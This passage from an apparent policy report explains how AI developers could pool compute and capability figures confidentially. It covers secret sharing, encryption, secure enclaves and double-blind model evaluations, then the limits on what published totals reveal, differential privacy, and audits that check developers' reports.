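The same method would give a true industry-wide figure for compute's share of R&D spending, one of the aggregates that Chan and colleagues propose. Companies could enter their compute and R&D spending in dollars without showing it to anyone, and the servers would reveal only the two industry totals needed to calculate the percentage.

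Addition is easy because each server can add its own shares without contacting the others. Multiplication is harder. If three servers each hold one share of each of two hidden numbers, the product has nine terms, and six of them combine shares from different servers. Exchanging those shares would expose the inputs, so the servers use random numbers prepared in advance to disguise the values they send each other. Checking whether a hidden number is above 35 takes many such steps because the servers have to work through its binary digits.

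A scheme could avoid the comparison by asking each developer to enter 1 if it used more than 35 units and 0 if it didn't, so that the servers only have to add. But a developer could then enter an answer that contradicts its own compute figure, which is impossible if the servers do the comparison.

These burdens matter for large datasets. Romanini identifies network traffic and long chains of sequential steps as the main ones. His team placed the servers close together in one cloud provider's data centres and rented spare machines at up to 90% below the usual price. That was reasonable for data already on the same cloud. It would be a poor way for the five developers to save money, because B runs a cloud business. If all three servers were on B's machines, B would physically hold all three shares of every competitor's figure.

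### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The developers would encrypt their figures with the same public key and send the encrypted results to one server. The server would combine the five results into an encrypted total, which the holder of the matching private key could decrypt to get 100.

The parties must now trust the holder of that key instead of the server, because the holder could also decrypt A's figure if the server handed it over. The usual remedy is to split the key among several organisations so that none can decrypt anything alone. Simple homomorphic schemes that can only add are fast enough for a compute total. Fully homomorphic encryption allows any calculation but is much slower. Both rely on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, whereas even someone with unlimited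 computing power could not work out A's figure from two of its three shares.

### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, uses hardware to keep out the owner of the machine. It is a protected area of a processor that runs agreed code and can prove which code it ran. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain the proof, which engineers call attestation. For the five developers, it would work like this:

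1. The developers agree on a short open-source program that accepts five numbers, outputs their sum and deletes everything else.
2. An operator starts the program in an enclave. The processor calculates a fingerprint of each layer of software as it loads, and signs a report of the fingerprints with a key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer put into the chip.
3. Each developer checks that the signature belongs to a genuine chip. It also checks that the report contains a random number it has just sent, which rules out an old report.
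4. Each developer compares the fingerprints with those it gets by building the same software from the public source code.
5. If everything matches, the developer sends its figure through an encrypted channel that ends inside the enclave.

The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with a temporary key that the operator's software can't read, so the operator sees only scrambled data. Trask and colleagues say the operator and the chip's manufacturer would have to collude to defeat the design. The developers also have to trust the lowest layers of the chip's software, which are closed-source and can't be rebuilt by anyone outside the manufacturer.

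Researchers have exploited flaws in real enclaves by inferring secrets from side effects such as timing, disturbing chips to make them misbehave, and manipulating how processors address memory. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype for testing AI models in Amazon's enclaves. Its fingerprint covers the enclave's base software, so users can reject a version once somebody finds a weakness in it. That protects later calculations but not figures that have already leaked. An enclave also holds all five complete figures while adding them, so one successful attack exposes everyone, whereas an attacker who breaks into one of three secret-sharing servers gets only random numbers.

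An enclave can run almost any program at close to normal speed. It could sort the figures or check them for implausible entries without the rounds of messages that slow such work under secret sharing.

Blanton and Kamm, in *Building Privacy-Preserving Technologies of Societal Impact*, report on a 2025 seminar where specialists thought secure multi-party computation would still be useful even if enclaves were fully secure and homomorphic encryption were fast. Anyone can inspect the software, while only some countries and companies can make or examine advanced chips. A contributor that runs one of the servers can block any calculation it hasn't approved. Engineers can also fix software more easily than hardware. Most participants build such systems and may therefore favor them, but their point about chips is strong if American and Chinese developers are to join the same scheme.

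### The Boston wage-gap study

The Boston council used a web application that researchers at Boston University had built to add up employers' payrolls. Besides the employers, the calculation needed only the university, which ran the server, and the council, which received the result.

Each employer's browser added a random number, called a mask, to every entry. It sent the university the masked entry and an encrypted copy of the mask that only the council could read. With the numbers from the earlier example, A would send 652 (its 40 units plus the mask 612) and an encrypted copy of 612. The university would add up the five masked figures and get 440. The council would decrypt the masks and subtract their total, 340, to get 100. The method amounts to secret sharing with two shares, so a developer's figure would be safe only if the university and the council didn't collude.

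About 40 employers took part in 2015 and about 70 in 2016. In 2017 the council analysed the pay of 166,705 employees at 114 companies, roughly 16% of the area's workforce. For every dollar white men earned, white women earned 75 cents, Asian women 71, Black women 52 and Hispanic women 49. The gender gap was wider than in official estimates.

The council has kept using the method. *The Boston Women's Workforce Council Finds a 30% Decline* (Wojtanik, 2023) reports that the gender gap fell from 30 cents to 21 in the 2023 round. Some of that change may reflect which employers volunteered in each round. Massachusetts has since adopted Boston University's technology to let companies comply with a state law on wage data, according to the university's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts*.

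Lapets and colleagues attribute much of the success to simplicity. Employers needed only a browser and a table that looked like a spreadsheet, and the organisers could explain the mathematics to people without technical training. Employers could also correct their entries before the deadline. Some still insisted that the university and the council sign non-disclosure agreements, although neither would hold any meaningful data about any individual firm. The researchers thought a "non-collusion agreement" with financial penalties would have protected the employers better.

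The team adapted the software in 2018 for nine Boston companies that wanted to track their spending with minority-owned businesses. During the collection, one company's entry exceeded the largest number the software could handle, 2^32 − 1, or about 4.3 billion. The team rebuilt the existing shares with a larger modulus, without anyone having to reveal an entry. The repair did reveal that this company's figure was above the old limit, but this did no harm because anyone could have worked that out from its public accounts. In a compute scheme, the same error could reveal which developer was the largest.

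### Estonia's tax and education records

In Estonia, researchers needed to link records about the same people in two government databases, which is harder than adding up totals. They wanted to know whether students, especially in computing, were failing to graduate on time because they worked while studying. The education ministry had the study records and the tax board had the employment records, but privacy rules kept the agencies from simply pooling them.

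The agencies secret-shared about half a million education records and ten million tax records among three servers run by two state IT agencies and Cybernetica, the company behind the Sharemind software. Sharemind's standard protocol keeps data private if at least two of the three servers are honest, and it assumes that all of them follow the rules. The servers matched people by comparing hidden identity numbers, and the analysts saw only statistical results. By later accounts, the study found no link between working and late graduation.

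Both projects addressed questions the data holders wanted answered. The organisations running the servers had little to gain from seeing individual records, and their legal duties gave them another reason not to look.

### How five rivals differ

A group of five AI developers would be much smaller than the Boston group and have more at stake. The Boston software required at least five contributors, so under the same rule one withdrawal would stop the calculation. Mistakes would also matter more. If B typed 300 instead of 30, the total would jump from 100 to 370, and no server would have enough information to identify the wrong entry. Lapets and colleagues warn that such mistakes often cannot be undone after the calculation.

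Finding neutral organisations to run the servers would be harder. A university might receive research grants from one developer and rent chips from another, while an auditor might have a third as a client. Putting the servers in different countries would prevent any one government from ordering all the operators to hand over their shares, but it could also make collusion harder to punish. Lapets and colleagues worried about this with an existing European service, because American employers might not know what remedy they would have if foreign operators pooled their data.

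AI developers can run their own servers, unlike Boston's employers, who needed the software to work in a browser. Each of the five developers could split its figure into five shares, keep one and send the other four to its competitors. Even if B, C, D and E pooled the shares they received from A, they would lack the one A kept. They could still find A's 40 units by subtracting their own combined 60 from the published total, which no method of calculation can prevent.

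This arrangement needs no outside operator, but any developer could block the result by switching off its server. Three outside servers, any two of which could finish the calculation, would be more dependable, though the developers would have to trust that no two operators would collude.

### Testing a model without seeing it

Capability figures raise a different problem because an evaluator has to run the model to get them. An enclave that neither side controls can hold both the developer's weights (the model's trained parameters) and the evaluator's private test questions.

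OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried this in 2024 with the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, 2024) gives a first-hand account of the trial. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, OpenAI's small public model from 2019, in place of its own models. The institute supplied five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers, in place of a confidential test. The enclave ran in Microsoft's cloud on an AMD processor and one Nvidia H100.

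*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes an evaluation in which Anthropic could read the evaluation code but not the questions, and the institute couldn't see the model's weights. The evaluator could see the model's architecture, which wouldn't be acceptable for most closed models. The two sides exchanged dummy versions of their material for writing and testing the code. Both had to approve the code, and the enclave's certificates proved that it had run only what they approved. The results went to the researcher who had started the evaluation.

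The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call, which is consistent with Beers and Toner's less precise figure of "under two hours" for the evaluation. People spent most of the 28 minutes reviewing and approving the code. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. The participants wanted something as simple as the padlock icon that marks a secure website.

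Beers and Toner were premature in concluding that model owners could no longer use privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive reasons to refuse outside researchers. The trial showed that two organisations could agree on a calculation and run it, but neither had entrusted a real secret to the enclave. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* later acknowledged this.

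In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reported tests that used real secrets. Outside evaluators had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a closed Google DeepMind model, in an enclave on Google's cloud. AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, used prompts about subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm from MLCommons, an industry group that maintains benchmarks. No model had processed those prompts before. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts about harmful content. Google couldn't see the prompts or the model's answers, and the evaluators couldn't see the weights.

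The evaluators still had to trust Google more than the design intends. Ideally, a developer can hide parts of its code only if the enclave confirms that those parts call no functions outside an approved list, none of which can send data out. Trask and colleagues admit that rewriting Gemini's software to meet this rule was too big a job, so some of Google's code ran without inspection, which AVERI knew and accepted. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report, and outsiders couldn't reproduce each build of the enclave's operating system. Google was therefore the model's owner, the cloud operator and part of the verification system. An enclave on another company's cloud, with an independent verifier, would give the evaluators better evidence.

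Scale is another obstacle. The trial used one H100 and a small model, while the largest models need many chips working together. Trask and colleagues warned in 2024 that the timing of messages between chips in a large cluster could reveal information about a model. Still, the 2026 team found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger bottleneck than computing speed.

An evaluator could eventually combine the two techniques. It would run the same private test on each developer's best model in a separate enclave, which would output 1 if the model crossed a danger threshold and 0 if it didn't. Each enclave would split its result into shares and send them to three servers, which could output the total, showing for example that three of the five models had crossed the threshold. Developers couldn't alter their results on the way to the servers, as they could if they reported the scores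 themselves. No published trial appears to have done this yet.

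## Publishing a total without exposing a developer

Even when a total is calculated in perfect secrecy, publishing it can leak information, because anyone who knows part of the sum can subtract it from the total. A separate set of methods, which provide output privacy, limits what readers can work out from the published figure. Statistical offices developed many of these methods for business surveys, where one or two large firms often dominate an industry.

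### What subtraction reveals

B used 30 units. When the scheme publishes a total of 100, B can work out that the other four used 70, so A used at most 70. If B, C and D share their figures with each other, they can work out that A and E used 45 between them. If E also shares its figure, the four can work out that A used exactly 40.

This can happen without companies conspiring. *Magnitude tabular data*, a chapter of the *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (2025), points out that a financial adviser working for several firms could do the same subtraction. So could an auditor or cloud provider with several AI developers as clients.

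Voluntary disclosure makes the problem worse. Suppose C, D and E publish their 15, 10 and 5 units and also contribute to the scheme. Anyone can subtract those 30 units from the total of 100 and see that A and B used 70 together. A and B can each subtract their own figure from 70 and learn the other's exactly. A's privacy therefore depends partly on what its smaller competitors decide to publish.

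Two totals can reveal more together than either does alone. Suppose developer E leaves the scheme, which then recalculates last year's total for the four remaining developers so that readers can compare it with the new one. If last year's published total was 100 and the recalculated one is 95, publishing it reveals that E's share was 5 units.

The two totals may come from different publishers. *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (Webb, Protivash and colleagues, 2025) describes this risk in the US Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages. The Bureau of Labor Statistics shares ownership of the data with 53 states and territories, each of which can publish its own tables. A reader who combines one state's tables with the Bureau's might undo the protection of another state's data. In AI, an international scheme might publish a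 total for all five developers while a national regulator publishes one for four of them.

Counts leak too, even though they contain no compute figures. Suppose the scheme publishes how many of the five developers have a model above some capability threshold:

- If the count is five or zero, everybody learns every developer's result.
- If it is four, the developer below the threshold learns that all its competitors have crossed it.
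- If it is one, the developer above the threshold learns that it is alone, which is valuable commercial information.
- If it is two or three, no developer can be sure of another's result without help.

### The p% rule

Statistical offices test a total before they publish it. Under the p% rule, they sort the contributions from largest to smallest, x₁, x₂ and so on, and treat the total X as unsafe if

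X − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁

With p = 15, the total of 100 passes because removing the two largest contributions leaves 100 − 40 − 30 = 30 units, which is more than 15% of the largest (6 units). The test uses the second-largest contributor because it can subtract the most from the total and so estimate the largest contribution most closely. B can subtract its own 30 units to get an upper estimate of 70 for A, which is 75% too high and so exceeds the required 15%.

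Now suppose the scheme also publishes the developers' total compute on the newest generation of chips, and that they used 25, 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 units. This category fails because only 2 units remain after the two largest contributions, which is less than 3.75 (15% of 25). B could subtract its 3 units from the published 30 and estimate A's figure at 27, only 8% too high.

A stricter version of the rule allows for collusion by subtracting more contributions. If B and C work together, 15 units of the total remain, which still passes. If D joins them, only E's 5 units remain, and the total fails because 5 is less than 6. The same thing happens if C and D publish their figures. Whoever runs a scheme therefore has to decide how many colluding developers it should withstand, and run the test again whenever a member starts publishing.

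Outside estimates also weaken the protection. The handbook describes an extension, the (p, q) rule, for cases where the second-largest contributor can estimate the smaller contributions to within q%. If B can estimate the combined 30 units of C, D and E to within 30%, it can place A between 31 and 49 units. If B can estimate them to within 10%, it can place A between 37 and 43, which is too close under a 15% rule. The total fails that rule when B's margin of error is below 20%, so better public estimates of small developers could make a safe total unsafe.

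Under the handbook, offices must keep p secret. If B knows that the total passed with p = 15, it can infer that 70 is at least 15% more than A's figure, which lowers its upper limit for A from 70 to about 61. This secrecy is awkward for an AI scheme, because members will want to know how well it protects them. The operator could keep p secret but tell them how many colluding members the scheme guards against.

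Offices group all the branches of one company before applying the test, so three AI laboratories with the same owner would count as one contributor. A contributor can also sign a waiver accepting the risk of exposure. If A signed one, the test would protect B instead, and the newest-chips category would pass. But A would probably sign only when the figure was flattering, so waivers could reintroduce selective disclosure.

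### Dominance and minimum-number rules

An older test, the (n, k) dominance rule, treats a total as unsafe if the n largest contributors account for more than k% of it. With n = 1 and k = 90, a total of 100 made up of 50, 49 and a remainder of 1 would pass, since no firm has more than 90%. But the second-largest firm could subtract its own 49 and estimate the largest firm's figure at 51, only 2% too high.

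Setting n = 2 fixes this, and the k that corresponds to p = 15 is then about 87. A and B account for 70% of the total compute, which passes, and for 93% of the newest-chips category, which fails. The dominance rule can also be too strict. In an example equivalent to the handbook's, the two largest firms contribute 52 and 50, and the remainder is 8. With p = 10, the p% rule allows the office to publish the total of 110, because the second firm's estimate of the largest contribution would be 15% too high. The matching dominance rule forbids it, because the top two firms have 93% of the total, which is above the 91% limit. The handbook recommends the p% rule for this reason.

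The simplest test is a minimum number of contributors, usually three. If a total had only two contributors, each could calculate the other's figure exactly by subtracting its own from the total. The same test can be applied to the difference between two releases. The difference between the totals of 100 and 95 comes from one contributor, E, so a scheme that tested differences as well as totals would not publish both.

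### Why one blank needs another

When a category fails, the usual remedy is suppression, which means leaving it blank. Suppose the scheme divides compute among three generations of chips. It would like to publish the last column of this table:

| Chips | A | B | C | D | E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest | 25 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 30 |
| Previous | 9 | 19 | 11 | 7.5 | 3.5 | 50 |
| Older | 6 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 20 |
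| All | 40 | 30 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 100 |

If the scheme suppresses only the 30, readers can recover it by subtracting 50 and 20 from 100. So the scheme has to suppress a second category, even though that category passes the test by itself. If it also suppresses the 20, readers know only that the two missing figures add up to 50, so the newest chips could account for anything from 0 to 50 units.

The second blank has to be large enough that readers think the newest-chips category could be as high as 31.75. Otherwise, B's estimate of A would be less than 15% too high. If the older chips had accounted for only 1 unit, the two blanks would have added up to 31, so suppressing both wouldn't have been enough.

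Webb and colleagues report that suppression removes about 60% of the roughly 3.6 million statistics in the US employment census. Even then, it protects only against someone who does arithmetic on the published tables and has no other data. In a scheme with five members, competitors can also infer from a blank that one firm dominates the category, and probably guess which one.

Merging categories is often better. The newest and previous generations together account for 80 units, which easily passes the test, and the scheme can then publish the figure of 20 for older chips. Readers can't tell the two newest generations apart, but they no longer have to interpret a blank.

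### Rounding, bands, delay and growth rates

If the scheme rounds its total to the nearest 25, a published figure of 100 could represent any total from 87.5 to 112.5. Even if B, C, D and E pooled their figures, they would know only that A used between 27.5 and 52.5 units. Rounding also hides E's departure, because 95 rounds to 100. It hides A's departure less well, since the remaining 60 units would round to 50.

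The amount of rounding has to suit the size of the contributors. The UK Office for National Statistics' *Overview of statistical disclosure control* compares two methods the office used for census tables: rounding combined with a minimum threshold, and cell key perturbation, which makes small random changes to the published numbers. Small changes can hide one person in a town, but a compute scheme would have to change its total by several units to hide much about A.

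A band such as "75 to 125 units" works like rounding, but readers are less likely to mistake it for an exact figure. However, if the scheme publishes every month and the band moves up in June, readers know that the total passed 125 at about that time. Yearly publication makes the date less precise. The handbook describes a method of publishing ranges in place of suppressed figures, but says that nobody has used it, partly because most users seem to prefer actual numbers.

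Anyone can still subtract after a delay, but the answer is less valuable. If A doubles its compute every year and a competitor learns A's figure of 40 units two years late, A already uses 160. But the competitor could project the old figure forward, and a government that wants early warning would also have to wait.

An industry's growth rate, like a company's, can reveal a withheld total, because anyone who knows last year's total can use the rate to calculate this year's. *Disclosure Limitation Methodology* (1994), a US government manual, says an office that has suppressed a figure must also suppress any change calculated from it.

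Publishing shares can reveal a suppressed figure in the same way. If the scheme publishes the total of 100 and says that 30% of it ran on the newest chips, it has revealed the figure for the category it meant to suppress. The handbook says that ratios usually need no protection except when readers can estimate the denominator closely, and here the scheme has published the denominator.

### Differential privacy

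The p% rule protects contributors against particular attackers with particular knowledge. Differential privacy gives a guarantee that holds whatever the attacker already knows, usually by adding random noise to the result. For a compute scheme, the contributor is the unit to protect. Let x be the list of all the developers' figures, and let x′ be a list that differs from it in one developer's figure. A method of publication M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair of lists and every set S of possible results,

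P(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) ∈ S)

Any change to A's figure can multiply the probability of any published result by at most e^ε, so a smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger privacy.

The amount of noise depends on how much one contributor can change the total. Suppose the scheme caps contributions at 40 units and counts anything higher as 40. Replacing one developer's figure can then change the total by at most 40. This maximum change is called the sensitivity. *Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy* (Fu and Wang, 2026) describes the standard method, which adds noise from a Laplace distribution, a curve with a sharp peak at zero. The distribution's scale is the sensitivity divided by ε, and its standard deviation is √2 times the scale.

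Suppose a competitor thinks two possible figures for A are equally likely. The last column below shows the most confident it could become about either one after seeing the published total:

| ε | Noise scale | Standard deviation | Greatest possible confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 57 | 73% |
| 3 | 13 | 19 | 95% |
| 10 | 4 | 5.7 | 99.995% |

At ε = 1, A is well protected even if all four competitors pool their figures. They can subtract their 60 units from the published total, but that leaves A's 40 plus noise, which exceeds 40 units in either direction 37% of the time. The same noise makes the total nearly useless to everyone else, and about one time in 25 the published total is negative.

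At ε = 10, the total is accurate enough for many purposes, but the guarantee does not rule out a competitor becoming almost certain of A's figure. Four colluding competitors would come within 3 units of it about half the time. A developer told only that a scheme uses "differential privacy" should therefore ask what ε is and whether the scheme protects a whole company or a smaller unit, such as a training run. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) provides official US guidance on assessing such claims.

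### Why the method suits millions of people better than five firms

The noise has to be large enough to hide any one contributor, however many others there are. In a count of a million people, one person changes the result by 1, so at ε = 1 the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4, which hardly affects a count in the hundreds of thousands. If there are only five firms and one accounts for 40% of the total, the noise has to hide that firm's share. Even if all contributors were the same size, it would take about 28 of them to bring the standard deviation down to 5% of the total at ε = 1.

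The cap is also difficult to choose, because it has to be set without looking at the figures. A cap chosen to fit A's 40 units would reveal A's size. A cautious cap of 60 would raise the standard deviation to 85. A cap of 20 would halve the noise, but A and B would each count as 20, and the total before noise would be 70 instead of 100. Seeman, Sexton and Pujol (2023), in *Privately Answering Queries on Skewed Data via Per Record Differential Privacy*, show the same dilemma with four shops that have 5, 5, 10 and 1,000 employees.

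Seeman and colleagues propose giving large contributors a weaker guarantee. Their method splits each contribution into blocks and protects each block. With blocks of 5 units, E has one block and A has eight. The limit on privacy loss rises with the square of the number of blocks, so A's limit would be 64 times as high as E's. A would probably object, since it has the most to lose.

Webb and colleagues question whether the noise needs to hide that a contributor is in the data at all, as ordinary differential privacy tries to do. Everyone knows that Disneyland exists and employs far more people than an ice-cream shop, and its owner publishes a rounded figure of 36,000 employees at its California resort. The precise count might need protection, but the fact that it is far above zero doesn't. Similarly, A may not mind competitors knowing that it is a large developer if they can't tell whether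 it used 36 units or 44.

They therefore protect a range around each contributor's true figure. Two figures x and y belong to the same range if their square roots differ by no more than a chosen amount γ (gamma):

|√x − √y| ≤ γ

With γ = 0.5, A's range is about 34 to 47 units and E's is about 3 to 7.5. The larger firm's range is wider in units but narrower as a percentage. Webb and colleagues argue that this matches what competitors can already find out, since large firms often publish rounded figures about themselves.

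A scheme could provide this protection by taking the square root of the total, adding bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and squaring the result. The published total would have a standard deviation of about 10 units, compared with 57 for the Laplace method at ε = 1. A competitor trying to distinguish two figures in A's range, and accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm, would recognise the alternative figure at most 26% of the time.

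For five developers, this looks like a better compromise than ordinary differential privacy. Even if four competitors colluded, they could work out A's 40 units only to within about 10, whereas without noise they could work it out exactly. However, they could still easily rule out a figure near zero. Webb and colleagues tested their methods on business datasets such as the US employment census, which covers more than 10 million workplaces, so applying them to five contributors would be new.

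### Repeated releases

Each release weakens the guarantee. In the simplest accounting, the values of ε add up, so ten yearly totals at ε = 1 give A's ten-year history the weaker guarantee of ε = 10. A's compute in one year is also a strong predictor of its compute in the next, so competitors can learn from the whole series.

Publishing more often makes this worse. Suppose the scheme publishes quarterly totals with an overall ε of 1 for the year, capping each quarterly contribution at 10 units and giving each release an ε of 0.25. The noise scale is still 40 (10 ÷ 0.25), but the quarterly total is only about 25. Adding up the four quarters gives a yearly total with a standard deviation of about 113, twice that of a single yearly release.

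The scheme also has to draw the noise for each total once and give the same answer every time. If it answered 16 requests for last year's figure with a new random error each time, a reader could average the answers and reduce the standard deviation of the error from 57 to 14.

If several servers calculate the total without seeing the inputs, they also have to add the noise without learning what it is. When each server supplies part of the noise, colluding servers can subtract their parts. Fu and Wang explain that the scheme then provides weaker privacy unless the servers add more noise than they would otherwise need.

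The servers can instead generate the noise jointly, but Fu and Wang found a serious flaw in several systems that do this. The systems draw a small random number, round it to the precision of their arithmetic, and multiply it by the noise scale. Suppose they round to two decimal places and the scale is 40. The noise is then always a multiple of 0.4. If the true total is 100, every published result is also a multiple of 0.4, but if the true total is 99.9, none is, so one published number is enough to distinguish the two totals. Fu and Wang attacked two research systems this way and succeeded almost every time. They fix the flaw by drawing the noise directly at the final precision, without multiplying it afterwards.

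### When developers know where the noise is

Noise can also change how developers behave. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models an auditor that measures several kinds of harm from an AI system, such as unfair rejections in different groups of people, and publishes a noisy statistic for each. The auditor has a limited privacy budget (the total ε) and limited capacity to follow up on what it finds, and it must divide both among the kinds of harm. A statistic given more of the privacy budget gets less noise.

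The developer sees this allocation and then decides where to spend its effort on reducing harm. It wants to limit the harm that the auditor is likely to notice, as well as its own costs, so it works hardest on whatever the auditor observes best. The auditor can anticipate this. It tries to minimise what Burnat and Davidson call the welfare-weighted observability gap:

gap = sum over all harms of w × (1 − πα) × g

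Here w is the importance of a harm, g is the amount of that harm left after the developer's efforts, π is the harm's share of follow-up capacity, and α is a score from 0 to 1 that rises as the noise falls. The gap is large when serious harms remain where the auditor sees little, but it does not predict how much harm the auditor will miss.

In their worked example, three harms are equally large at first, but harm 1 is three times as important as each of the others. The total privacy budget is 3:

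| | Equal allocation | Focus on harm 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up capacity | One-third each | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Privacy budget (ε) | 1 each | 2.4, 0.3, 0.3 |
| Developer's effort | 0.177 each | 0.375, 0.049, 0.049 |
| Harm remaining | 0.838 each | 0.687, 0.952, 0.952 |
| Harm remaining, weighted by importance | 4.191 | 3.966 |
| Observability gap | 3.308 | 2.742 |

Focusing on harm 1 reduces the gap by 17%. The developer nearly stops working on the other two harms, which matter less. Weighted harm falls by only about 5%, so much of the improvement comes from the auditor seeing the important harm more clearly.

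Burnat and Davidson then simulated audits with more kinds of harm and used an algorithm to search for good allocations. Compared with an equal allocation, the algorithm's allocations reduced the gap by 5–14% when all harms were equally important and by 20–44% when they weren't. When importance varied, they also did 13–20% better than allocating resources by importance alone. With a very small privacy budget, the allocations tested performed about equally well. Burnat and Davidson also show that auditing hardest where the initial harm is largest isn't always best.

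All of this evidence is synthetic. The developer in the main simulations responds perfectly to the auditor's plan, and nobody has tested whether real companies do. The privacy guarantee covers the individuals in the audit data, such as people whom a screening model rejected, but not the developer, whose failures the audit is meant to expose. The results therefore don't show how to hide A's compute.

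The incentive problem does carry over. Suppose developers know that a compute scheme will publish a precise figure for final pre-training but a blurred one for internal AI assistants. A developer that wants to hide a large training run could label some of the work as internal assistance. The scheme's designers should therefore consider where developers would move compute before deciding which categories to blur. The size of the effect is unknown, because Burnat and Davidson assume the developer can't tamper with the measurements, whereas in a compute scheme the developer supplies them.

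### Matching the remedy to the output

| Output | How it leaks | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Total, such as 100 units | Contributors subtract the figures they know; two totals expose a developer that leaves | Apply the p% rule with an allowance for collusion and published figures; test differences between releases; round the total or add noise |
| Share, such as 30% on the newest chips | Multiplying it by the total gives the category's figure | Test the category as if publishing it; merge it with another or withhold the share if it fails |
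| Band, such as 75 to 125 units | A change of band shows that the total has just passed an edge | Fix wide bands in advance and publish once a year |
| Count, such as developers past a capability threshold | Zero or five exposes everyone; one or four lets one developer work out all the others' results | Publish "none", "one or two" or "three or more", and get every developer's consent in advance to publish "none" |

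## Checking reports and keeping developers in the scheme

Suppose developer A enters 20 units instead of its true 40. In the secret-sharing example, it could keep the random numbers 612 and 845 and send server 3 the share 563, which looks just as random as the original 583. The servers follow every rule and return 80, the correct sum of what the developers entered, and the scheme keeps A's false figure as private as it would have kept the true one.

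Everyone except A now has the wrong total. D, with 10 units, thinks it has an eighth of the industry's compute instead of a tenth. A knows it underreported by 20 units, so it can add them back and get the true total of 100. So even a developer with no regulator to fear could gain from a false entry, because it would learn the true total while misleading its competitors.

A statistician who could read the forms might notice that A had reported 20 units two years in a row while its competitors' figures doubled. Input privacy removes that safeguard, so the scheme needs other checks.

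### Five ways to check a figure

These are listed roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Check | What it detects | What it misses | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed statement with a penalty | Nothing by itself, but it makes a lie punishable | Any lie that stays hidden | Nothing |
| Commitment opened to an auditor | A developer that gives the auditor one figure and the servers another | A figure that was false from the start | The figure, to the auditor |
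| Range and consistency proofs | Typing errors, negative entries, categories that don't add up | Any plausible lie | Only that the figure passed |
| Random audit | Wrong totals and mislabelled jobs | Chips that appear in no record | Computing records, to the auditor |
| Comparison with chip purchases, cloud bills and electricity use | Undeclared chips | R&D work that the developer labels as something else | The size of the fleet, to whoever compares |

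**Signed statements.** A senior officer of each developer signs a declaration that its figure follows the reporting template, and a contract or law sets a penalty for signing a false one. A then can't excuse a false figure by saying it misunderstood the form. The declaration is most useful if an employee later reports the lie, but somebody then has to prove what A entered. If the servers have deleted their shares, A can claim that it entered 40.

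**Commitments.** A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope that A hands over before the calculation. A picks a random number r and publishes

C = g^x × h^r

Here x is A's figure, r is a random number, g and h are public numbers, and the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime. Nobody can work out x from C, because every possible figure matches C for some value of r. A can't later claim a different figure, because finding another x and r that give the same C would mean solving a problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The random number is needed because there are only a few hundred plausible figures, and without it a competitor could try them all.

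Multiplying the five developers' commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their figures. If the servers also add up the five random numbers and publish the result, anyone can check the total against the commitments. A therefore can't commit to 40 to show the auditor and then enter 20 in the calculation, because the published total of 80 wouldn't match the commitments. The mismatch wouldn't identify A, so the auditor would have to open all five commitments. But if A commits to 20 from the start and shows the auditor records with the same figure, the checks won't find a mismatch.

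**Range and consistency proofs.** With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can convince others that a statement is true without revealing anything else. To prove that its figure lies between 0 and 255, developer A writes it as eight binary digits and commits to each one. A then proves that each digit is 0 or 1 and that together they give the committed figure. For example, 40 is written as 00101000 (32 + 8).

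This would stop B from typing 300 instead of 30. It would also stop a cruder fraud, possible in the earlier example, in which A enters 980. Because the servers keep only the last three digits, 980 has the same effect as −20. The published total would be 40, and B, with 30 units, would have no obvious reason to doubt it.

A could also prove that its eight categories of R&D compute add up to its total, or that this year's figure is between half and five times last year's. But A could pass both tests while lying, by halving every category so that they add up to 20, the same total it reported last year. Tight limits also create a problem for honest developers. A developer whose compute grew sixfold couldn't produce the growth proof, and everyone would learn from its failure that something unusual had happened.

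**Random audits.** A developer has no financial reason to lie if

audit probability × penalty > gain from misreporting

Suppose understating its compute is worth $20 million to A, perhaps because A avoids closer supervision, and each developer has a one-in-five chance of being audited each year. The penalty has to exceed $100 million to deter A. If the auditor would find the lie only half the time, the penalty has to exceed $200 million.

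Commitments make audits cheaper because an auditor can open those from earlier years. If every audit covers the previous four years as well as the current one, there are five chances to audit a false report instead of one. The probability of at least one audit is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%, so a penalty of about $30 million would be enough, provided the auditor always finds the lie and A cares as much about a fine in five years as about one today. A voluntary scheme may have no power to impose even that penalty. Its members could each pay a deposit that they forfeit for a false report, since the threat of expulsion would do little to deter a developer that wants to leave anyway.

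An auditor could focus on large developers, whose errors matter most, but in a confidential scheme the auditor doesn't know which ones they are. The servers could pick a random unit from the hidden total and reveal only which developer reported it, which would give A a 40% chance of an audit (40 units out of 100). But A could cut that chance to 25% by reporting only 20 units (20 out of 80). Repeated draws would also gradually show which developers are large. With only five developers, it is probably simpler to audit all of them every year and choose at random which of their records to check.

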